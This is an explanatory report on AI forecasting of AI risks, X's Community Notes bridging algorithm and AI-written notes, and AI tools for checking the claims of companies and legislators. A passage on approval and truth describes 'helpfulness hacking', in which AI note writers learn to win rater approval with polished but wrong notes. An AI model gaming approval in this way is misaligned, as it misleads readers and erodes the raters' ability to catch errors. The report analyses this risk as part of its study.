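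The same people expected too much of climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. The median superforecaster thought that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. General forecasting skill didn't help much either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts did better on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

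Later forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Five months later, the institute reported probable parity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer cup about two months before one did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes another miss from the same summer, when leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous prize problems in mathematics, during 2026.

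Skilled forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the case at hand. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, have often been more accurate. An AI forecaster that has learned the usual method, or that follows a prompt to favor the status quo, may make the same mistake as the human forecasters who use it.

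Some experts reply that the misses are much weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 5 percent likely should happen about 5 percent of the time. And because most AI abilities rise together, a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace between 2022 and 2026 would miss on nearly every AI question. The superforecasters gave the four results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these numbers, about 3 in 100,000. If one hidden cause drove all four, the misses would reflect a single error, and the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the smallest of the four numbers.

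The reply is fair as a defense of the forecasters' general skill, but it gets somewhat weaker each year that they have seen the earlier misses and still guess too low. It also offers little reassurance about early warning, because a shared mistake about the pace of AI could make the legislature's forecasts about hacking, weapons and loss of control all too low in the same year. Asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not solve this either. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the models then raise every AI-related estimate without really working out what fast progress would imply.

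### Forecasting what a decision would change

Legislators would also like to know whether requiring outside tests would reduce the danger. To answer that, they need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some condition holds. The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its staff expect gradual improvement, though they thought the systems of 2026 were still behind top superforecasters. They are preparing a new benchmark.

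Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of something else. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI systems are close. If they are, the legislature will see alarming reports and pass the testing law with probability 0.9. If they aren't, it will pass the law with probability 0.2. Assume that the law halves the risk of an attack in both cases:

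| State of the world | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems close (20%) | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Dangerous systems not close (80%) | 20% | 1% | 2% |

The probability of an attack, given that the law passes, is (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.8 percent. Given that it doesn't pass, the same calculation gives about 2.5 percent. A legislator who compared the two figures would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it. The legislator needs a causal forecast, which compares the world with the law to the same world without it.

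One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of background factors, as in the rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), which is too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which experimenters can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

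*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 cases in which published research had established the effect of a real policy. The models could draw on causal knowledge, but they failed when the correct answer was counterintuitive. AI policy may well include such cases. For example, in one of the race models discussed earlier, clearer information could make a frontrunner more willing to race.

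Long-range forecasts are also harder to evaluate. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7 percent chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. A rival system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and habits, and nobody can score them for 14 years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

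Researchers can check long-range forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known. For instance, the probability of a successful attack by 2028 cannot be higher than the probability of one by 2030. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied similar checks to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose probabilities contradict one another.) If forecasts fail such a check, at least one must be wrong, but passing does not show that they are accurate.

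### Why a good track record says little about rare disasters

Anyone can now ask an AI forecaster about catastrophic risks. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus manager asked the company's new Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80 percent of humanity by 2100. As the formula above shows, a good Brier score on ordinary questions is poor evidence that a forecaster's answers to questions like this one are accurate.

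A forecaster could understate a rare danger tenfold without visibly affecting its place on a leaderboard. If an event has a true chance of 1 percent and the forecaster says 0.1 percent, the expected penalty for the error is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 Brier points. That is about one two-hundredth of the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI entries in early 2026.

Adding more questions of the same kind distinguishes the two forecasters only slowly. If 100 independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 37 percent chance that none happens, in which case the complacent forecaster gets the better score. The two would need to answer roughly 2,000 such questions before the accurate forecaster's expected lead reached twice its standard error. A logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses, penalizes underestimating the risk more heavily when the event does happen,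 but it would still take about 1,000 questions by the same standard, and there are not that many independent AI disasters to learn from.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100, so it gave no good reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

### What turns a probability into a warning

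Suppose the legislature sets up an alarm for an AI-caused failure of the power grid, an event with a 2 percent chance in any year. The alarm goes off in 80 percent of the years in which a failure is coming and in 10 percent of the years in which none is. In 1,000 such years:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

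Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about 14 percent, are correct. An alarm still gives the legislature a lot of information, since it raises the probability from 2 percent to 14 percent, and silence lowers it to about 0.5 percent. But officials who expect every alarm to mean disaster will see about six false alarms for each true one and may start ignoring them. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would make about 62 percent of the alarms correct.

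Whether a 14 percent probability is high enough to act on depends on what officials would do. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above C/L. Suppose delaying an AI release costs society $50 million and would prevent a grid failure costing $1 billion. The threshold is then 5 percent, so the legislature should act on the alarm even though it is probably false. If the delay would prevent only half of the expected damage, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Officials can agree on a threshold before anyone knows which company the next forecast will reflect badly on.

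A warning must also leave enough time to act. If outside testers need three months and the company needs two more to fix what they find, a warning four months ahead comes too late to prevent the failure. Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they look, so the legislature has to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for an earlier warning. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. On that evidence, better forecasting can add about eight months of warning. Any gain also depends on updating forecasts as the evidence changes, and research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* found that language models typically revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently.

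Forethought suggests that a forecasting tool point out precursors, or earlier events that would signal trouble, and warn users when a question falls in an area where its record is weak. Precursors could help with forecasting rare events. An AI system's success in breaking into a simulated power network is far more common than a real blackout, so a forecaster can build up a record on questions about such tests. However, nobody has measured how well forecasters judge the risk of a real blackout from these simulated results. Forethought concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

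Someone must have a duty to act on the forecasts. For example, a rule could require the regulator to order outside tests within 30 days, and the company to postpone the release, if the forecast probability that its next model can break into a test network exceeds 10 percent. Without such a rule, busy officials can easily ignore a forecast. But the rule also makes forecasts harder to score, because a warning that leads to a successful repair looks like a false alarm afterwards. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by recording two probabilities beforehand, one if the regulator acts and one if it doesn't, though AI systems handle such conditional forecasts less well.

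### Expert forecasts that decision-makers can already consult

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters and compares their forecasts with the public's. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey round from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Both the experts and the superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. They thought it would most likely begin with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.

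The institute also asked how much the risk of catastrophe depends on the speed of AI progress. It defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
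|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The cybercrime figures are the easiest to use because the FBI publishes losses every year. Within a few years, people can see which path is closer to the actual losses and how good the panel was. The catastrophe figures are much harder to check. The difference between 0.08 percent and 1 percent by 2030 amounts to (0.01 − 0.0008)², or about 0.000085 Brier points, almost the same as the undetectable error in the example above. A legislature can reasonably conclude from these figures that experts think fast progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely, but it has no track record to help it choose between 1 percent and, say, 3 percent.

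The panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute did not count this as a "yes" because the question concerned first releases and the models were already public. A legislator following only that forecast would have missed one of the year's most important government actions on AI. Several related questions, including one about restrictions after release, would have covered it.

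## AI fact-checking and community notes

A legislature has to judge claims about past events as well as forecasts. Suppose the head of the AI company repeats on the social network X that the testers found nothing to worry about, although their report lists two serious faults. A correction has to be accurate, and both the company's admirers and its critics have to accept it. It also has to appear before most people have read the post.

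X tries to correct misleading posts through Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have introduced or tested similar systems. AI systems have written notes on X since September 2025, and by June 2026 a single AI writer was producing more than half of the notes X displayed.

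### How X decides which notes to show

In the first pilot of Community Notes, a note counted as valid if 84 percent of raters found it helpful. A rule like this lets a large or well-organized group push its own notes through. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall testing several replacements, including variants of the method Google uses to rank web pages. They settled on a bridging algorithm, which favors content approved by people who usually disagree.

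A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The baseline is how readily raters approve notes in general, and the rater intercept is how much more generous or strict one rater is than average. The software infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in past ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, but in practice left-leaning raters get negative numbers and right-leaning raters get positive ones. When the rater and the note lean the same way, the last term raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

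*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives 0.40 as the threshold for showing a note, the same value as in X's early documentation. A note scoring −0.08 or below is labeled "not helpful", and anything in between needs more ratings.

For example, suppose two raters have viewpoints +1 and −1, and the baseline plus the rater intercept is 0.2 for each. The first rater approves a note and the second rejects it. If i is the note's intercept and f is its viewpoint, the ratings fit exactly when 1 = 0.2 + i + f and 0 = 0.2 + i − f. Adding the two equations gives i = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. The other rows of the table can be calculated the same way.

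| Rating from the +1 rater | Rating from the −1 rater | Note viewpoint | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Shown |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Shown |

In this simplified model, more support from one camp doesn't raise the first note's intercept. If eight more people with viewpoint +1 approve the note, nine out of ten raters like it, but the same two equations still fit every rating and the intercept is still 0.3.

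The real calculation also penalizes large values, with intercepts penalized five times as heavily as viewpoints. The software therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints when it can. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, because it stays the same size while each rating adds evidence to outweigh it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty weighs as much as ten ratings, and everyone approves of a note that would score 0.8 without it. With n ratings, the note scores 0.8 × n/(n + 10). Five ratings give 0.27, which is too low for the note to appear, and twenty give 0.53. On X, a note generally needs at least ten ratings before it can appear.

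X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check that it follows its own rule. When *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, 99.7 percent of the results matched the statuses on X.

### How AI came to write most of the notes

Note writers mostly research and summarize, which language models can do quickly. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The group, which included academics and members of X's team, argued that people trust a note because of who evaluated it rather than who drafted it. Human writers would still be needed because they do better with breaking news, obscure subjects and posts that can be understood only by knowing how readers will take them. The ratings would also help train the AI writers.

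X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by mid-November an AI account was the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that eight bots wrote half.

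The most detailed figures come from Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes and built the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, so they are evaluating their own product. The system works roughly like this:

1. A post becomes available to AI writers after users request a note on it or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true.
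2. A model predicts whether any note on the post could win enough approval, and the system drops most posts for which this looks unlikely.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X. Each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, that resemble recent failures, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.
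5. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

Few posts get through all of these stages. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The system passed 116,649 of them to the next stage, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed a Community Writer note on 946 of those posts.

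In those weeks the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes shown, and its notes received 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human notes. X now shows 86 percent more notes a day than just before AI writers arrived. AI has therefore added many notes, although the figures don't show how many of the posts with only AI notes would have received a human note without AI.

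X has also tried having AI and raters work on a note together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post and an AI system drafts a note. Volunteers then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system revises it.

### How raters judge AI-written notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Unlike most earlier tests of AI fact-checking, this one relied on ordinary volunteers who did not work for the experimenters.

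X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came after the human ones and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many notes would pass the threshold for display was too small to distinguish from chance.

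Individual ratings also favored the AI notes, by an estimated 0.10 or so on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The small advantage among right-leaning raters matters a great deal because a bridging algorithm needs approval from both sides. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes much more often than people did, while human writers more often linked to other posts on X. This difference in sources could partly explain the gap, though the experiment didn't test it.

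Volunteers, who can attach reasons to their ratings, were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for good sources and neutral language, and less likely to complain of bias or speculation. But they called AI notes unnecessary more often, in 37 percent of critical ratings compared with 26 percent for human notes. The AI sometimes corrected jokes and personal opinions as though they were factual claims. Critical ratings called AI notes incorrect 24 percent of the time and human notes 23 percent. The AI's advantage seems to lie more in presentation and sourcing than in accuracy.

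### What a note does to a post, and how late it comes

Miller and colleagues cite two studies of what happens after X attaches a note to a post. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped by 46 percent, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. In the second study, a note also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. This is some evidence for the change in incentives that Forethought hopes for, since an author who deletes a post has reacted to being caught, but it doesn't show that the author posts fewer falsehoods afterwards.

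A note can't reduce the spread that happened before it appeared. Chuai's group also estimated that an average post gets half of its views in the first 79 minutes. The team at X replies that most posts attract little attention, and that the viral posts on which notes appear keep spreading for up to 24 hours. Both may be right about the posts they have in mind. The table is based on the assumptions that a post loses half of its remaining reposts in each half-life and that a note cuts later reposts by 46 percent. The ten-hour half-life is an invented value for a viral post.

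| The note appears after | Reposts prevented, half-life 79 minutes | Reposts prevented, half-life 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 35% | 44% |
| 5 hours | 3% | 33% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 9% |

A five-hour delay is realistic, since that was about the median for notes in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, according to Baxter and colleagues. Professional fact-checks of some of the same claims took two to four days. X has since made the scoring faster. It also notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared, and it can attach a note about a picture or video to every other post that uses it. Critics still complained late in 2025 that notes were slow. An analysis submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, also found them slow. The analysis reports that X began testing a new scoring method that November in response to such criticism.

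AI writers remove only part of the delay. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. But half of the posts in its fastest feed were more than three hours old when they reached it, because users had to draw attention to them first. The median age was about ten hours in the smallest feed, which contains the posts with the most requests. Once proposed, a note still has to collect ratings.

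Nobody knows how many misleading posts never get a note in time. Counting them would require a list of all the posts on which people who disagree would accept a correction, and Coleman, who runs Community Notes, says that X has no such list. X can count the notes that are never displayed. Only about 10 percent of human-written notes that get enough ratings to be judged are displayed. More than half of the undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, so they have had almost no chance of being displayed. Some of the notes that aren't displayed are wrong or pointless, and these figures don't separate them from accurate notes that too few people saw.

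### Asking a chatbot directly

Someone who doubts the company head's post can also ask a chatbot instead of relying on the volunteers. Early evidence was discouraging. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people judged news headlines with or without a fact-check from an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot correctly identified about 90 percent of the false headlines but was often unsure about the true ones. Its answers did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe a true headline when the chatbot wrongly called it false, and more likely to believe a false one when the chatbot was unsure about it.

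Later chatbots can search the web, and the results have improved. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million requests that X users sent to Grok and to a bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. For 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with the professionals about 55 percent of the time and Perplexity about 58 percent. The professionals agreed with one another only about 64 percent of the time. The gap between the bots and the professionals is uncertain, since a percentage based on 100 posts has a standard error of about five points.

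In an experiment the same researchers ran with about 1,600 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's verdicts when they knew the source. A chatbot can thus leave readers better informed when its answer is right, but its maker's reputation affects who accepts its verdicts, and its maker can change its instructions.

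Grok now has several roles in checking a single post. A user's question to Grok can bring the post to the AI writers, and the Community Writer then uses Grok to draft the note. Li and Bakker found that human writers sometimes rely on Grok too, and that links to it made up 2.6 percent of the sources they counted in human notes. If Grok gets the testers' report wrong, a human note and an AI note may contain the same mistake, which researchers call a correlated error, and a rater could take the notes' agreement for independent confirmation.

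### Notes and highlights for everything people read

Forethought sketches a system that would allow notes on any website. AI systems would write the notes, and classifiers would predict whether most readers of a given page would find them helpful. A note could then appear immediately, and readers' actual reactions would later be used to check the predictions. X, by contrast, shows a note only after people have approved it. Forethought's design would save the hours spent on ratings, but readers would see notes wrongly predicted to be helpful before anyone had objected to them.

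Money is less of an obstacle than volunteers' attention, which is harder to increase. Forethought estimates that examining one post costs one to ten cents. In June 2026, the Community Writer considered about 123 posts from its largest feed for each note that X displayed, so each displayed note would cost between $1.20 and $12 at Forethought's prices. The true cost may be several times higher, because X's system makes many more model calls per post than Forethought allowed for, but it would still be small for a post that a million people see.

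Forethought's rhetoric highlighting deals with writing that misleads without stating a falsehood. The software would split a text into its explicit and implied claims, look up the passages the text cites, and check for problems such as selective quotation, loaded language or a statistic that doesn't support the conclusion. It would then underline the few problems worth showing and explain each in one line. A legislator reading a company's brochure about its system might see "independently tested" underlined and learn that the cited report covers an older version. Writers could also check their own drafts before publishing.

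The estimate of at least $1 for an hour of highlighting assumes very cheap models. The estimate for notes implies prices of $10 to $100 per million tokens, at which an hour of highlighting would cost $30 to $300. Even at the highest price, a publisher could mark up a page for about $10, or a tenth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

Highlighting also requires judgment that notes can often avoid. A note can address a question with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph comes from an earlier war, but readers may reasonably disagree about whether a phrase is manipulative or just vivid. Forethought suggests starting with people who have a strong reason to care, such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists. One of its proposed products would only check whether a cited paper supports what a text claims. That is the most promising place to start, because readers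 can compare the two passages and see whether the software is right.

### Why approval is not the same as truth

The bridging algorithm doesn't measure whether a note is true. In the earlier example, a note repeating a falsehood that both camps believe gets an intercept of 0.8, while a true note that one camp rejects gets 0.3 and stays hidden.

Baxter answers that people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to approve the same note only when it is very accurate. A study cited by Miller and colleagues gives some support for this, finding that 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Community Notes* (2025) concludes that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate "at least in some domains". There is plenty of published evidence about vaccines, so the result may not extend to claims about an unreleased AI system. The study also covered notes that won approval,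 so it does not show how many accurate notes failed to win it.

Coleman asks whether those hidden notes are worth showing, even when correct, if they won't inform people. Readers who think a note is unfair may trust the whole system less. Hiding such notes is sensible for a platform that wants to persuade readers on both sides, but it means that the legislature can't treat the absence of a note as a sign that the company head's claim is true.

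According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the algorithm also measures viewpoint along only one dimension because X wants to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, though X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. A left-right dimension captures much of the disagreement on most political subjects. But on AI, people on the left and right may share a mistaken belief, while the few who know better are scattered across both camps. The algorithm would then count the shared mistake as agreement across a divide.

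AI writers could learn to please raters at the expense of accuracy. Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win approval writes polished notes that sound neutral and cite many sources but are wrong. Existing systems already reward approval. The Community Writer includes a model trained on what people found helpful, and X lets an AI writer with a 20 percent success rate submit 500 notes a day, compared with 50 for one with a 10 percent rate.

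Human rating protects readers only if raters reject inaccurate notes more often than accurate ones. Suppose that 10 percent of submitted notes are wrong, and that raters approve 12 percent of the accurate notes but only 3 percent of the wrong ones. About 2.7 percent of displayed notes would then be wrong. If better writing raised the approval rate for wrong notes to 12 percent as well, 10 percent of displayed notes would be wrong, the same share as before rating. The success rate that X uses to reward AI writers would also rise.

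No one has shown that this is happening, but the two evaluations of AI notes would probably not have detected it. Miller and colleagues measured approval, and Li and Bakker also measured the general reliability of the cited websites. A more direct test would be to have independent experts check a random sample of displayed AI notes each month. Li and colleagues suggest also helping the raters, by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, but they concede that these assistants may make the same kinds of errors as the AI writers.

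They also worried that AI would overwhelm the raters with notes and drive away human writers. So far the Community Writer has used fewer ratings per displayed note than other writers, mainly because it withdraws weak notes early. The effect on volunteers is harder to see. Indicator points out that a small group of bot operators now influences which languages and topics get notes, and the remaining volunteers may feel they are no longer needed. If those volunteers stop rating, nobody will be left to check the AI's notes.

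People can also attack the ratings directly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X displayed about three hours after a false post. The person who wrote the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and X stopped showing the note after about a day. The magazine found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another. In the simplified model, extra negative ratings from one camp change nothing if the camp has already rejected the note, but they can pull the note below the threshold if the camp had partly approved of it.

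If the testers' report is confidential, a community note on the company head's post can't link to it, so raters have little besides their existing opinion of the company to judge the note by.

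## Using AI to scrutinize companies and governments

A community note deals with a single post, usually one that has already attracted attention. To find out whether an AI company generally keeps its safety promises, a legislature would have to read years of blog posts, testimony and filings, then trace the important claims to their evidence. Journalists and analysts already do this work, but it takes so long that they can cover only a few people and companies. AI could make it fast enough to do routinely.

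### Rating a speaker's past statements

Forethought sketches a reliability tracker that would work like this:

1. Software collects the public statements of a person or organization, with their dates.
2. It picks out specific claims and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. A language model compares facts with primary sources and predictions with later events, and checks whether the speaker kept each promise on time.
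4. The software combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim. Readers can look up how it reached the rating.

Rating factual claims and promises separately matters because a combined score can mislead. Suppose the AI company has made 400 factual claims, 380 of them true, and 10 safety promises, of which it kept 4. Its combined score is 384 out of 410, or about 94 percent, although it has broken most of its safety promises. The company could raise that score by publishing more trivial truths. The rating for promises alone is 40 percent, but with only 10 promises the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

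Forethought considers such a tracker more or less feasible today, and early prototypes exist. Evaluating one claim might take thousands of tokens, and a meaningful track record might need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. For example, 500 claims at 4,000 tokens each would use two million tokens, which would cost $20 to $200 at the prices Forethought assumed in its estimate for community notes. A newspaper could pay for the assessment once and publish it. Forethought also suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to investors who trade on them.

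Many claims are too vague to score as simply true or false. Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible interpretation and average the results. Suppose the company head says that testers found "nothing to worry about". If 60 percent of readers take this to mean that the testers found no serious faults, which is false, and 40 percent take it to mean that they found no reason to stop the release, which is true, the claim scores 0.4. A plain statement that the testers found no serious faults would score 0, so speakers could improve their ratings by being vague. A tracker could discourage this by also publishing how often each speaker makes vague claims.

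On controversial subjects, Forethought would either let users choose which sources to trust or mark the claim as controversial. Letting users choose may make the tool acceptable to more people, but the same politician would then have a different score for each audience. That weakens the shared reputation that is supposed to deter lying.

People with bad ratings may also sue. Forethought thinks it would probably help to publish the method in full and to make clear that the tracker only reports what the method produces. Publishing the method would also let outsiders check the ratings, which is especially important if the tracker runs on a model made by a company it rates.

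### Following a claim back to its evidence

In Forethought's design for provenance tracing, software splits a document into claims and tags each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It then follows the citations backwards and guesses at sources the writer didn't cite. It rates each source it reaches, allowing for conflicts of interest and for groups of authors who cite one another. The results go into a public database where people can endorse or dispute each link.

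The legislature might find that a newspaper took the company head's claim from a press release, which relied on a company blog post, which relied on a summary of the testers' report. To trace the claim back to the report, the software has to interpret four links correctly. If it is right 95 percent of the time at each link, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Forethought warns that errors could accumulate this way. It sees no obvious technical barrier to building the system, but covering everything would be expensive, and getting started is hard because the system seems most useful once it is large.

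Goldhaber and Sourbut, in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, propose sharing the results of such searches so that one person's investigation saves work for everyone else. They would keep the map of claims and evidence separate from judgments about whom to trust, which each application could make for itself. This makes the map easier to share than a database with built-in reliability scores, because people who disagree about a newspaper's reliability can still agree that it took its story from a press release.

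### Finding motives in public records

Governments and large companies employ analysts to work out what their rivals are doing and why. Much of the information they use is public, including financial disclosures, organizational charts and past behavior, but the analysis is expensive. Forethought suggests automating this work, known as open-source intelligence. A reader could click on a news story and get about a page of notes on who stands to gain and what the event suggests about things the public can't observe. The software would combine the story with a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organizations involved.

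If the AI company suddenly announced a delay, the tool might suggest a failed safety test, a shortage of chips or a deal with a regulator as possible explanations, and list the evidence for each. Language models are reasonably good at producing such hypotheses, but it is much harder to tell which one is correct, and readers may mistake a plausible guess for a finding. Forethought recommends building a track record on subjects where the truth eventually comes out, such as company earnings, and using the hypotheses to make predictions that people can check.

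### Digital Democracy in California

One tool already in use is Digital Democracy, run by the news organization CalMatters (2024). It is a database of every word spoken in the California legislature's public hearings, every bill, every vote and every dollar given to a politician. AI scans these records and suggests story ideas to reporters at CalMatters and other newsrooms. The public can use the website for free.

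The National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* describes a tool that links votes with campaign contributions and flags unusual voting patterns and possible conflicts of interest. The tool can also send alerts about particular legislators. Ryan Sabalow, a CalMatters reporter who uses it, told Editor & Publisher that when he worked for a small newspaper, he cared mostly about what his two local lawmakers were doing.

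The tool is best known for showing how legislators kill bills by not voting. A California bill needs votes from a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting "no" but doesn't put a "no" on the member's record. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* describes an investigation, made with CalMatters, that showed how lawmakers quietly kill popular bills. It followed grieving parents who wanted tougher laws against fentanyl dealers. CalMatters also credits the database for stories on the oil industry's success in the legislature, a costly fight over gambling rights, and tax breaks that benefit some cities.

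A year after its award-winning first investigation of missing votes, CalMatters checked again. It reported in The Almanac, a local newspaper, that lawmakers were still dodging difficult votes, although a number of them then promised to do better. The tool made evasion much easier to detect, but a year of exposure did not end it.

The reported results are mainly stories by CalMatters and its partners. Reporters might have found some of them without the tool, and the results include no comparison with newsrooms that lack it. Editors also keep reviewing the database for errors, and Sabalow says that reporters still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes. The California State Senate's *What did California lawmakers talk about this year?*, which summarizes another story from the database, reports that lawmakers barely discuss most bills in public before acting on them, often after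 secret negotiations with lobbyists. Software can compare votes with donations, but it can't analyze negotiations that nobody recorded.

### What analysis of public evidence can miss

These tools can analyze only the evidence they can get. Signs of misalignment may exist only in a company's private logs, and evidence of a bid for power may exist only in private messages between executives and officials. Forethought concedes that people often hide the most in situations where analysis would be most valuable.

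Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI company is hiding a serious fault, and an AI tool searches the public record for signs of one. If there is a hidden fault, the record contains a sign of it 20 percent of the time, and the tool detects that sign 90 percent of the time. The tool then catches 18 percent of hidden faults. If it raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the probability of a hidden fault falls only from 10 percent to about 8.4 percent.

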